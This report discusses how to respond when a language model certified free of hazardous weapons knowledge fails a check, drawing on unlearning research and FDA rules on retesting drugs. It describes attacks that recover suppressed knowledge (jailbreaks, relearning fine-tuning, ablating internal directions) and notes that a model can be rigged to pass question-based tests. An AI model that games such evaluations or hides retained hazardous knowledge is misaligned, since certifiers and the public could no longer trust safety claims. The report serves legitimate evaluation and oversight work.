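# What to do when a model certified free of hazardous knowledge fails a check

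## What the certificate claims and what a failed check could mean

Large language models can pick up hazardous knowledge from the text they are trained on. Hazardous knowledge is information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), includes actionable information about biological agents, chemical synthesis, cyberattack techniques and weapons design in this category. A developer can try to remove such information, and may one day want an outside body to certify that the removal works. Suppose that body then tests one certified model and finds the knowledge there. Someone has to decide whether to distrust the test, the model, or everything the developer has made in the same way.

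### Keeping knowledge out and taking it out

In data filtering, the developer uses software to remove text about the hazardous subject from the training data before training the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) designed a two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents for training, using almost no computation. A classifier (a small model trained on examples that experts had labelled) then scored the rest for hazardous content, and the software discarded those above a threshold. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

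Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more finely, removing single tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeping the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was about as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, though O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Developers of biological models also rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model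 of genomes, whose developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the material. The developer assembles a "forget set" of unwanted text and a "retain set" of text whose content should survive, then trains further. In a common version each update is

θ′ = θ − η_r ∇L_r(θ) + η_f ∇L_f(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L_r and L_f for its prediction error on the retain and forget sets, and η_r and η_f for the sizes of the two adjustments. The minus sign lowers the error on text worth keeping; the plus sign raises it on text to forget. Another method, representation misdirection (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards random directions when it processes hazardous text. The attraction of all this is price, since retraining a large model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

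Early hopes for unlearning were high. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argued that if unlearning removed a model's hazardous knowledge, the model could not help an attacker even if it was "jailbroken", meaning that a user had talked it out of its refusals. That protection depends on the knowledge actually being removed.

### Absent or only suppressed

Shankar and colleagues separate three conditions. Under behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the information in response to ordinary prompts, but its parameters may still contain it. Under representation-level attenuation, the internal traces of the information are weaker but recoverable. True forgetting means that the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. They consider only true forgetting adequate for hazardous knowledge, and they found no unlearning method that reaches it.

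Experiments by Łucki and colleagues are strong evidence that unlearning left hazardous biology knowledge in the models they tested. When they cancelled certain directions in the unlearned models' internal activity, without changing the weights, accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. In each method tested, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights accounted for the entire effect of the unlearning.

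Filtering gives better grounds for claiming that knowledge is absent, because a model cannot memorise a document it never processed. But filters miss some material. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from stray French phrases in them. A few mislabelled documents might teach a model some virology in the same way. The absence of hazardous knowledge also doesn't make a model harmless. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt contained it.

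How much it matters whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed depends on who has access to the model. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch what users type and block some of it. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can resume training it, which may recover suppressed knowledge that years of questions did not reveal.

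### What a certifier could attest

A removal pipeline is the documented process meant to leave a model without hazardous knowledge. It covers filtering, training, any unlearning and internal tests. A certifier could attest to the pipeline alone, after checking the filters, the data logs and whether staff followed procedure. It could instead attest to a model, stating that a particular set of parameters passed certain tests on a certain date. In this report, a certificate is a third party's statement that both a pipeline and the models it produces meet a stated removal standard.

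In 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued that most of the effort to ensure a medicine's quality should go into the manufacturing process. Its *Guideline on General Principles* of process validation, since replaced, held that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product", partly because some end-product tests have limited sensitivity and do not reveal every variation that affects safety. The argument applies fairly well to language models. No finite list of questions covers everything a model could output, and a model can be rigged to pass the questions on the list. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts and then simply lowered the scores the models assigned to the forbidden answers. This defeated their full set of question-based tests in 12 of 45 cases.

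There are two reasons to test finished models rather than rely on process audits alone. First, a process audit depends heavily on records the developer wrote. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against companies "checking their own homework" and cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a lesson in excessive self-certification. They point to financial auditors, who verify particular claims as well as assessing a company's internal controls. Second, even an honest developer's staff can apply a bad filter exactly as documented, and the flaw shows up in the finished model.

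Testing every model thoroughly would take expert time, computing power and comparison models that are expensive to train, so a certifier would probably test only a sample. It would then trust the untested models because they came through the same pipeline, so a failure in one model would cast doubt on the others.

### How to look for knowledge in a finished model

An outcome check tests a finished model for hazardous knowledge rather than auditing how the developer made it. The cheapest kind is a list of questions. The usual list is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which had 4,157 multiple-choice questions when it appeared in 2024 and cost over $200,000 to write. The version described in *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but safe to publish.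 A high score is therefore a warning sign, but it falls well short of showing that a model could guide someone through an attack.

Scores on such lists can be too high or too low. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the biology part. They therefore dropped every question that three other models had guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second version that scores each answer without showing the model the other options.

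A low score may mean only that nobody asked in the right way. In expert probing, specialists or automated attack programs search for wording and context that bring the answer out. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, compared unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that originally scored 69% on the biology questions. RMU lowered the score to 25%, and a method called SimNPO lowered it to 26%. Under the most successful of several attacks, the RMU model reached 28% and the SimNPO model 60%. But the RMU model also scored only 26% on harmless questions from neighbouring areas of biology, all of which the original model had answered correctly, so some of its apparent ignorance may be the result of general damage to the model.

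Relearning tests go further and alter the model by training it on relevant text, then measure how quickly the removed knowledge returns. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of such training on a slightly later Llama model restored about 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. RMU therefore did badly on this test, although it had held up against both questions and attacks on a different model. Some other models in the same experiment regained very little accuracy, but their general behaviour had already collapsed, so a small gain doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists relearning.

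The last kind of check examines the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while processing text, rather than its answers. A "probe" is a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in those patterns. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe read a secret perfectly from a model edited not to reveal it, and one to three steps of training on the secret brought it back; the unedited model needed two. Fifty steps of training on other material did not bring it back, so the result can depend on the choice of training text. Probes can also fail to show how easily a model relearns what was removed. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), RMU left the least residual knowledge of five methods in probe tests with fictional material, 0.09 against 0.33 for simple gradient ascent on one small model, but RMU's effect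 reverses readily under relearning.

### What a pass mark has to specify

Since these checks can disagree about the same method, "free of hazardous knowledge" means little until the certifier has defined a passing result. The definition needs a score on a named set of questions. It also needs an amount of further training after which the model must still pass, and this is harder to set. Without a training limit, every model would eventually fail, because any capable model will learn virology if someone trains it on enough virology. The return of the knowledge therefore proves nothing unless we know how much training it took. O'Brien and colleagues tested up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training.

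The budget in turn needs a baseline. *DETER* (2026) tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, to the attacker's advantage and measured how much training a protected model needed to match one trained without filtering. That amount is the work the safeguard adds for an attacker. Measuring it requires an unfiltered version of the certified model, which for a large model means a second full training run, so a certifier might have to accept a smaller stand-in.

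It is also worth checking that a clean model would pass. When Yang and Yeung applied a plausible set of fixed thresholds to models that had never seen the forbidden facts, the models met the full standard in only 1 of 45 cases. Repeating the same training recipe also gave noticeably different results, so a pass mark needs to allow for chance. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found a similar problem with a common measure of whether a model has forgotten particular records. The measure is the rate at which a score tells deleted records from unseen ones, and 0.5, the rate expected by chance, is supposed to indicate forgetting. A model retrained without the records got 0.257, but 0.523 when they replaced the "unseen" records with better-matched ones. Their rule is to try the test on a model known to be clean and discard the test if that model fails. Both experiments used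 small models and neither concerned weapons, but following the rule is a small burden for a certifier compared with wrongly failing a model. Gulati and Wunder also require that general performance stay nearly intact, which keeps broken models from passing.

A usable pass mark might require that, after 300 million tokens of further training on specified biology text at the most effective learning rate the tester can find, the model still scores a stated margin below its unfiltered twin and performs normally elsewhere. Even then, a pass is modest evidence. Yang and Yeung say that passing their own screen means only "not demonstrably retaining".

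### Three causes of a failure

When a certified model fails a check, the test may be at fault. The questions may have been guessable, the text used for retraining may have contained the answers, or a clean model might have failed too. In that case, the result doesn't show that the model contains hazardous knowledge, and it isn't grounds for doubting the certificate or the sibling models (others made by the same pipeline, or sharing a stage of it). The certifier still has to examine the fault, because it may have used the same test to pass other models, and a test that wrongly fails one model may wrongly pass another. A developer will naturally favour this explanation, which is a good reason to require positive evidence that the test was at fault.

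The model may instead contain the knowledge because of a mistake that affected it alone. An engineer might have loaded an unfiltered copy of one dataset, or later fine-tuned the model on unscreened documents. The certificate should then no longer cover that model, but it can still cover others from the same pipeline if the records show that the mistake did not affect them. The mistake also casts some doubt on the certification of the pipeline, because the pipeline includes internal tests that should have caught it.

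Finally, the pipeline may be flawed. A filter that overlooks papers in a certain language will overlook them every time, and an unlearning method that only suppresses knowledge will do so in every model. The certificate's central statement is then false, and every sibling that shares the flawed stage is suspect, including those that passed. Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering changes with model size, so a flaw that makes one sibling fail the check could go undetected in another.

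The failing score looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires running the test on a clean model, examining the records of that one training run, and checking the sibling models. Meanwhile, people continue to use the models and, if the weights are open, to download them.

### No one issues such certificates yet

As of December 2026, no regulator or certifier appears to issue a certificate of this kind. In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues wrote that rigorous third-party auditing of the most advanced developers "does not yet exist" in the form they propose. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and assessments were one-off. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, lists filtering of training data as one example of a safety measure.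 Developers who sign the code report their measures to the Commission's AI Office, but such a report is not a third party's confirmation that hazardous knowledge is gone. In the United States, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) proposed that the government set up an accreditation and certification programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to clarify liability for biological harms.

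Shankar and colleagues conclude that the field cannot currently certify that any unlearning method in use truly removes knowledge. An honest certificate for an unlearning pipeline could therefore promise only that the model resisted the tests its certifier had run.

A failed check is therefore still a future problem, and no AI regulator has a record of dealing with one. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Medicine makers also work under process controls, test samples of what they produce, and sometimes get a failing result that could be due to the laboratory, the batch or the factory. Rules, court rulings and recalls have settled much of what they must do next.

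## The US drug regulator's procedure for a failing test result

Drug makers call a batch's test result out-of-specification when it falls outside the limits set in advance for the product. These limits can come from the drug's approved application, an official book of standards or the manufacturer. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), which revises guidance from 2006, covers what the manufacturer should do next.

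The guidance isn't binding. It uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. But many of its steps rest on binding regulations, which FDA inspectors cite against firms that skip those steps. The FDA wrote the guidance for chemical tests, such as measuring how much active ingredient a tablet contains, and not for biological assays, which vary more. It also excluded manufacturers that release batches based on process data instead of single laboratory results. The exclusion matters here because a certifier who trusts an untested model based on its pipeline is doing something similar. The FDA has not endorsed any analogy between its guidance and the testing of language models.

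### Phase I: looking for a laboratory error

In Phase I the laboratory checks whether it made a mistake, if possible before anyone throws away the prepared samples. A chemist who suspects a temporary instrument fault can inject the same solution again, but only if the laboratory has kept it. If the reading changes, the instrument was probably at fault.

Responsibility starts with the analyst who ran the test. In chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components, the analyst may inject a solution of known composition at intervals. If the readings for that solution are wrong, the laboratory should not use data from the suspect period. An analyst who spills part of a sample should record the spill and stop the test. Finishing it just to see the result would let the laboratory cite the spill only if the result was bad.

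The supervisor then goes over the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, and checks the calculations, instruments and chemicals, without assuming a cause. The laboratory may discard the result only if there is clear evidence of an error. The FDA expects such errors to be fairly rare and regards frequent ones as a sign of poor training, badly maintained equipment or careless work.

Evidence is easier to preserve for a model than for a tablet, because testers can copy the weights exactly and the copies don't decay. A certifier should keep the weights it tested and a cryptographic hash of them, a short string that changes if any parameter changes. It should also keep the prompts, the raw outputs, the grading software and the random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run). After a relearning test, it should also keep the further-trained copy, which is the closest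 equivalent to the chemist's test solution. Evaluators can then regrade the old outputs or rerun the same questions on the same copy.

As a counterpart to the known solution, the certifier can run the test on one model known to be clean and another known to contain the knowledge, just before and after testing the certified one. Gulati and Wunder's rule of discarding any test that a clean model fails is the same idea. A drug laboratory should already know that its method works, because regulations require manufacturers to validate each method's accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and reproducibility. Tests for hazardous knowledge have no such validation record, and clean models mostly failed the standard that Yang and Yeung tried. Phase I for a model may therefore have to examine the method itself, which takes longer and gives the developer more to dispute.

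*Cdymax India Pharma Private Limited* (2025), an FDA warning letter to a maker of drug ingredients in Bangalore, shows how much proof of laboratory error the regulator expects. The firm tested two preparations of a sample, and both failed because of an unknown substance. It retested them in their original vials and in new ones, and got four more failures. Then it made fresh preparations, got passing results and threw out all six failures, arguing that the first solutions could have been contaminated during preparation. Nobody had identified the contaminant or its source, and the batch was still in distribution in the United States. The FDA replied that a possible laboratory error is not enough to close Phase I, and requested an independent review of four years of the firm's laboratory incidents.

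An AI developer whose model fails a relearning test might likewise suggest that the text used in the test contained the answers. Someone can check this by searching the text, but until they find answers there, the suggestion has no more support than Cdymax's.

### Phase II: production records and other batches

If Phase I doesn't establish a laboratory error, the manufacturer's quality unit, the staff with authority to approve or reject a batch, opens a full investigation. It follows a procedure written in advance and brings in every department and site that might have played a part, contractors included. Its written record should set out:

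- the reason for the investigation
- the steps in manufacturing that may have caused the problem
- what the production documents show, with an actual or probable cause
- whether the problem has happened before
- what the firm has done to correct it.

The quality unit also has to consider what the result means for batches already distributed. If the cause is the design of the product or the process, the FDA considers a redesign essential.

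Once the quality unit has confirmed the failure and found its cause, it can reject the batch, but the investigation must continue because the same cause may have affected other batches. The binding rule is 21 CFR 211.192, *Production record review*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations. It requires a manufacturer to investigate a failure "whether or not the batch has already been distributed" and to extend the investigation to other batches of the same drug, and to other drugs, that "may have been associated with the specific failure".

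"May" sets a low threshold, so the manufacturer has to look at a second batch as soon as a link to the failure is plausible, before anyone has shown that the batch is bad. The link depends on what caused the failure rather than on the product's name. If the cause was a contaminated ingredient, the investigation has to cover other drugs containing that ingredient, but it might exclude a batch of the same drug once records show that the batch was made from another supply.

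Deleting a failed model would likewise leave most questions about the failure unanswered. The developer would need to use its training records to establish which datasets went in, which filter version and threshold screened them, what fine-tuning followed, and whether internal tests of earlier models had given any warning. Companies that supplied or cleaned the data are the equivalent of contract manufacturers. The investigation would also cover any sibling model that shares a suspect stage. The developer can't do this without the records, so a certifier should make keeping them a condition of the certificate.

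It is less clear who should run the investigation. Drug makers investigate themselves, and the FDA inspects their work later. Even when an outside laboratory finds the failure, it hands its data to the manufacturer's quality unit, which opens Phase II. Under the same arrangement, an AI developer would judge its own pipeline after an outsider had found the failure. The developer's engineers will have to do much of the work because they know the records, but there is a good case for letting the certifier set the scope and decide when the investigation can close.

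### Retests and resamples

A retest repeats the test on the same sample that failed. It can reveal a faulty instrument or a dilution error, but it is easy to abuse. Suppose a bad sample has a 30% chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing at least once in five tests is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The FDA calls repeating a test until it passes and then disregarding the failures "testing into compliance", and regards the practice as unscientific.

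The manufacturer should set the maximum number of retests in writing before testing begins. The number may depend on how variable the method is, but it shouldn't change with the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after that many retests, the manufacturer must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. The FDA often considers it important that a second analyst do some of the retests, and this analyst should have at least as much experience with the method as the first. If the laboratory has clearly identified an error, the retest replaces the original result, although the original data stay on file. If it hasn't, passing retests don't cancel the failure, and the laboratory reports every result for the quality unit to weigh.

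Firms still break this rule. In April, the FDA sent a warning letter, *Active Cosmetics Manufacturing Inc* (2026), to a maker of skin products that had released batches after they passed retests, without thoroughly investigating why the first tests had failed. The 2022 guidance doesn't cover these tests, which were microbiological, but the FDA again relied on regulation 211.192.

For a model, a second evaluation team could rerun the same test on the same weights. The certifier would file the number of runs and their settings beforehand and attach all the results, including failures, to its report. The result of a relearning test depends partly on chance, so it is debatable whether a run with a new random seed is a true retest.

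A resample is new material from the same batch, either spare units collected with the original sample or a fresh collection. The manufacturer needs a reason to think the first sample was unrepresentative, such as widely different results from several portions of a single mixture despite a correct analysis. It then puts the new sample through the same validated method. If the sampling method was itself inadequate, the manufacturer has to develop a better one.

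Resampling is less useful for models, because every copy of a set of weights is identical. Testing a fresh copy helps only if the tester might have received a damaged file or the wrong version. A sibling model came from a separate training run, so it is more like another batch. Testing it isn't resampling, and its pass doesn't clear the model that failed.

A partial fix can also leave a shared fault in place. The FDA's *Spa De Soleil, Inc* (2026) is a warning letter to a California firm that had inadequately investigated 51 failing results from the water it used in its products. Staff resampled and retested the water to get passing microbiological results. They also closed some of the valves where bacteria had turned up, but left valves elsewhere on the same system available for use. The FDA replied that a result at any one point can indicate the condition of the whole system. If several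 models share a data filter, withholding only the model that failed would be like closing one valve, because the other models may have the same fault.

### Averages and outliers

A laboratory may average its readings if the written method provides for it in advance. For example, the method might define one result as the average of two or three injections of the same solution and limit how far they may differ. A single odd reading within that limit does not count as a failure. But the FDA rejects averaging a failing result with later retests, because the average hides the differences between the individual results.

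In two of the guidance's examples, a drug must contain between 90 and 110 percent of the stated amount of its ingredient, and three test results average 90 percent, which would pass. In the first example, the initial result is 89 percent and two retests give 90 and 91. All three results are close to the lower limit, and the FDA reads the two passing retests as tending to confirm the failure. In the second, the initial result is 80 percent and the retests give 85 and 105, so the three results span 25 points. The retests don't confirm the initial result, but they may not be reliable either, so they don't justify releasing the batch.

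Some methods produce one result by averaging several complete tests. If some of these tests pass and others fail, but all the values are within the method's normal variation, the passing values are no more likely to be true than the failing ones. The FDA therefore advises treating the average as a failure even when it falls within the limits.

The FDA's *ABS Corporation* (2026), a warning letter to a maker of animal drugs in Nebraska, describes a case in which the firm did not follow this procedure. One lot failed with a result of 4.03 (the published letter redacts what the number measures). The firm retested three bottles and got 4.49, 4.51 and 4.40, the last of which also failed. It released the lot anyway, and its reply to the inspectors indicates that it had averaged the three retests. By then its own investigation had found that the lot failed because staff had skipped a required adjustment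 during production.

A model's score on a list of questions is an average, which is acceptable if the certifier fixed the list and the scoring beforehand. But an average can hide knowledge of a particular subject. For example, a model might guess at random on 800 four-option questions, getting 25% right, and correctly answer 90% of another 40 questions, all about one dangerous virus. Its overall score would be 28%, close to what guessing alone would produce. The FDA rules out averaging when drug makers check whether the tablets in a batch contain equal doses, because the test is meant to detect differences between tablets. A certifier should likewise report scores by subject and by method of attack, because a model has the knowledge even if only one attack in ten brings it out.

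A statistical outlier test identifies values that lie far from the rest, but it can't show why they do. For chemical tests on a uniform sample, the FDA lets laboratories use it only to learn how far a result lies from the mean. They may not use it to discard a result, and the guidance cites a 1993 court opinion, *United States v. Barr Laboratories*, in support. The trade article *FDA Updates Guidance on Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* reports that the 2006 version had let firms use outlier tests as auxiliary evidence of a result's significance.

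The rules are less strict for biological assays, where laboratories may sometimes leave out extreme values because the tests vary so much. Relearning tests also vary from run to run, but it would be a mistake to let a developer leave out a run in which the knowledge came back unusually fast, because the tester may have found good settings that an attacker could also find. The FDA itself doesn't accept outlier tests when the product's variability is being tested, because an extreme value may be accurate.

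### How an investigation can end

The quality unit may invalidate the result only if a documented event in the laboratory can reasonably explain the failure. The result then doesn't count in judging the batch, and the firm must correct the laboratory problem. A certifier that invalidates a failed check could leave the certificate in place, as long as the model passes a sound version of the test.

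If the investigation confirms the result, the manufacturer must reject the batch. The inquiry becomes a batch failure investigation and extends to other batches and products under 211.192. Limits on testing no longer apply, because further tests can't reverse the rejection and may help find the cause. Corrective and preventive action must then remove that cause so that neither the same failure nor a similar one happens again. Likewise, a model with a confirmed failure should lose its certification, and its siblings should be investigated. Testers could then attack the failed model any number of times to learn what it contains.

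An investigation is inconclusive when it neither finds a cause for the failing result nor confirms the failure. The quality unit may then release the batch, but it must still give the failing result full consideration, and the FDA tells it to err on the side of caution. In the guidance's example, the limits are again 90 and 110 percent, and the first result is 89.5. Seven retests give 99.0, 98.9, 99.0, 99.1, 98.8, 99.1 and 99.0. The retests differ by at most 0.3 points, and the first result is more than nine points below the lowest of them.

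The retests alone would not justify releasing the batch. In the example, the laboratory has also looked thoroughly for an error and found none, the production records contain nothing unusual, the process has a good history, and other tests of the batch are consistent with the retests. The quality unit might conclude from all this that the 89.5 result didn't reflect the true quality of the batch. If it decides that the cause was outside manufacturing, it still has to follow up, because the laboratory probably made an error and missed it.

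The same pattern is weaker evidence that a model is free of hazardous knowledge. Suppose one relearning run recovers such knowledge, seven do not, and the training records look clean. A chemical assay can err in either direction, and seven close readings are a good guide to what is in the tablets. A test for knowledge is more likely to miss knowledge than to find knowledge the model lacks. The wrong prompt or learning rate can leave real knowledge hidden, but a model rarely gives detailed, correct answers about something it never learned. The main exceptions are leaked answers and guessable questions, and testers can check for both. Once they have ruled those out, the run that recovered the knowledge should count for more than the seven that did not. A certifier might then reasonably suspend the certificate, especially for an open-weight model, since nobody can retrieve copies already downloaded.

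### Reporting within three working days

If the drug is already on sale, the manufacturer can't wait for the investigation to finish before reporting the result. The eCFR's *§ 314.81 Other postmarketing reports* requires a company with an approved new or generic drug to send the FDA a field alert report within three working days of receiving certain information about distributed products, including an out-of-specification result on a distributed batch.

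Under the FDA's *Field Alert Report Submission Questions and Answers* (2021), if a contract laboratory sees a failure on a Friday, the company must report it by the close of business on Wednesday. The company need not report if it has scientifically invalidated the result by then, for instance by confirming a laboratory error. It must report even if it has already found and corrected the cause, and a recall notice does not replace the report. A failure in a batch that hasn't left the factory doesn't need a report, unless the investigation shows that distributed batches fail too.

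For an AI model, distribution would begin when the public can use it or, with open weights, when the developer uploads the files. A failure found before release would need no alert unless it implicated a sibling model already in use. Exempting results that the developer invalidates before the alert is due seems less wise, because it would encourage developers to rush to a finding of test error. They could instead report the failure at once and correct the report later.

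Who receives the first report also matters more for models than for drugs. Patients who are told about a bad batch can stop taking it, but a public notice that a downloadable model contains weapons knowledge would help people who want to misuse that knowledge find the model. A confidential alert to the certifier and the sites hosting the weights would avoid this. It would need to go out faster than a field alert, because the three working days allowed for a field alert can mean five calendar days of further downloads.

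## United States v. Barr Laboratories: the limits on retesting

In the early 1990s, US regulations required drug makers to investigate failing test results but didn't define a failed batch or limit how often a laboratory could repeat a test. Judge Alfred Wolin of the federal district court in New Jersey had to rule on both points in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), a case against a generic drug maker.

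The ruling has limited legal force. Wolin was deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order made before a full trial, and one district court's decision doesn't bind other courts. In its *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993), the FDA recommended the ruling to its inspectors as a guide to retesting, but told them not to treat it as law or binding precedent. Wolin was also interpreting drug law, so his ruling has no authority over the certification of AI models, though a certifier could use his reasoning.

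### The inspections and the lawsuit

FDA inspectors visited Barr's factory in Northvale, New Jersey, in 1989. They reported that the firm had not validated its manufacturing processes (shown that they reliably produce drugs within the limits), did not investigate failures and did not explain its retests. In 1991 they returned to Northvale and inspected a second factory, in Pomona, New York, where they criticised 19 products. They inspected both factories again in February 1992 and listed 122 criticisms, many of them repeats.

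Barr sued the FDA in April 1992, and the government sued Barr in June. The two were already on bad terms. In the company history *Barr Laboratories, Inc*, Covell recounts that Barr's founder, Edwin Cohen, told a congressional committee in 1989 that FDA officials took bribes from generic drug makers. More than 40 FDA employees and company executives later pleaded guilty to fraud or corruption charges or were convicted of them. Barr was not implicated, and Cohen believed the FDA was delaying one of his drugs in revenge. Wolin compared the parties to "a humorless warden and his uncooperative prisoner". A certifier and a developer could become just as hostile, which is a good reason to name someone in advance who can settle a dispute over a failed check.

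### What counts as a failure

The government argued that a batch fails as soon as one result falls outside the limits, unless the firm can invalidate that result. The official limits already allow for variation in the test and the instrument, so the government thought a firm deserved no further allowance. Barr argued that a batch fails only if more testing confirms the first result.

Wolin thought the government's definition was extreme. Its own expert had testified that one failing tablet out of a million tested would make the whole batch fail. The regulations require an "appropriate laboratory determination" before a firm releases a drug, and Wolin read this as leaving room for scientific judgement. Even David Mulligan, the FDA inspector who testified for the government, conceded that a batch need not fail if there are scientific grounds for calling the failing result an anomaly.

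Barr's definition had a different fault. It allowed a firm to treat the retest as the investigation. Wolin required an investigation after every failing result. For a single failing result, this could be an informal check by the analyst and a supervisor, with a written record, much like Phase I of the current guidance. Under his ruling, a failing result doesn't make the batch a failure if the investigation traces the result to a laboratory error or if enough valid retests overcome it.

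An unexplained failing result has to stay on file even if retests have outweighed it. When a firm uses its past batches to show that a process is reliable, it may leave out a failing result only if an investigation has traced it to a mistake by an analyst or operator. A failure can therefore count against the process even if it is too weak as evidence to reject the batch. The same rule would suit certified models. Even if a certifier let a model keep its certification after one unexplained failure and many passes, the failure would stay on the pipeline's record, and a similar failure in a sibling model would make the first one look much worse.

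### Three causes, and what else to examine

Wolin recognised three causes of a failing result. A laboratory error, such as a miscalculation or a faulty instrument, is no evidence against the drug, and he named no other batches to examine after one. An operator or other "non-process" error occurs when, for example, someone adds the wrong amount of an ingredient or a machine breaks down. The firm then has to look at other batches and products that the same employee or machine handled. A process error occurs even though the staff and machines follow the plan, perhaps because it sets too short a mixing time. The firm should then examine other batches of the drug and other drugs made by similar procedures.

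These causes correspond closely to a faulty test, a mistake in one model and a flawed pipeline. Wolin adds a way to trace a one-off mistake. Suppose an engineer's script loaded an unfiltered dataset into one model. Investigators should check every model built with that script, including models from other pipelines, but they can skip sibling models built without it.

Sometimes nobody can find the cause of a failed test. Wolin accepted that analysts make mistakes that leave no trace, but he still required firms to investigate. He gave them 30 business days to finish, which the FDA's inspection guide cut to 20.

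### When to retest and when to stop

A laboratory may retest only after an investigation has begun, because the findings determine how much retesting is appropriate. If the analyst made an identifiable mistake, a few retests can replace the spoiled result. If the cause remains unknown, the laboratory needs more retests to learn whether the first result was an anomaly or a reason to reject the batch. If the fault lies in manufacturing, the first result was genuine, and a firm that keeps retesting to get a pass is testing into compliance.

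Wolin also required firms to set a stopping point in advance, as the present guidance does, and to reject the batch if the results were still unsatisfactory at that point. He declined to set a single number of retests, since the right number depends on the drug's history, the kind of test and the results from other stages of production. It's a little awkward to require both a limit fixed in advance and a judgement that varies from case to case, but a firm could satisfy both by writing different limits for different tests and product histories before it sees any results.

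Barr's procedure was much cruder. When the laboratory found no cause for a failure, two more analysts each retested the sample. If both retests passed, the laboratory averaged all three results and released the batch when the average was within limits. With limits of 90 and 110 percent of the stated dose, a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass on an average of 90.3, although the true figure could easily be below 90. Mulligan called it a "real gamble" to assume that the true value was 91. Barr's own statistician, Sanford Bolton, also testified against the procedure. Barr pointed out that other firms used it, but Wolin answered that common practice can fail to meet the regulations.

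If the average failed, Barr then took a new sample from the batch. Wolin ruled that a firm may do this only if it has evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative.

He also wrote, in a footnote based on Mulligan's testimony, that three passes in four tests, or five in six, can't overcome an unexplained failure, "but possibly 7 of 8". That remark became better known than the rest of the ruling.

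### The arithmetic of testing into compliance

The deficient drug in the earlier example fails each independent run of a test with probability 0.7. Its chance of at least one pass is 66% in three runs and 97% in ten, so a firm that tests into compliance will release most of its bad batches. *A History of the OOS Problem* (BioPharm International, 2007) mentions firms that ordered seven or eight retests in search of a pass. Eight runs would give this drug a 94% chance of passing at least once. Repeated retesting to obtain passing results was also among the problems behind a court decree against Warner-Lambert, a much larger company than Barr, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter.

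The same drug has only a 0.3⁷ chance, or about 0.02%, of passing seven runs in a row. Seven straight passes would be strong evidence that the drug was not deficient in this way.

To judge a mixed set of results, we also need to know how often a good drug fails. BioPharm International describes limits set two standard deviations either side of the average, and a good drug will fall outside them about 5% of the time by chance. The table uses that figure to compare how likely each kind of drug is to fail once and then pass every retest.

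| Results | Deficient drug (fails 70% of runs) | Good drug (fails 5% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure, 2 passes | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| 1 failure, 3 passes | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| 1 failure, 5 passes | 0.17% | 3.9% |
| 1 failure, 7 passes | 0.015% | 3.5% |

On these assumptions, a failure followed by two passes is still more likely to come from the deficient drug, so Wolin was right to reject Barr's rule. After a failure, seven passes favour the good drug by more than 200 to one. Five passes already favour it by about 23 to one, so seven is not a special threshold.

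The right number of retests depends mostly on how often the test catches a deficient product. If a deficient drug fails only one run in ten, the chance that it fails once and then passes seven times is 4.8%, compared with 3.5% for the good drug, so seven passes would not cancel out the one failure.

Tests for hidden knowledge may well be closer to this second case. If an attack brings out the knowledge in one run in ten, a model that has the knowledge will pass seven runs in a row 48% of the time, and only 29 straight passes would bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share the same prompts, training text and learning rate may all miss the knowledge for the same reason. A certifier should measure how often its test detects the knowledge in a model known to contain it, and use that rate to set the number of runs, rather than copying "7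 of 8".

### Statistical objections and the FDA's reply

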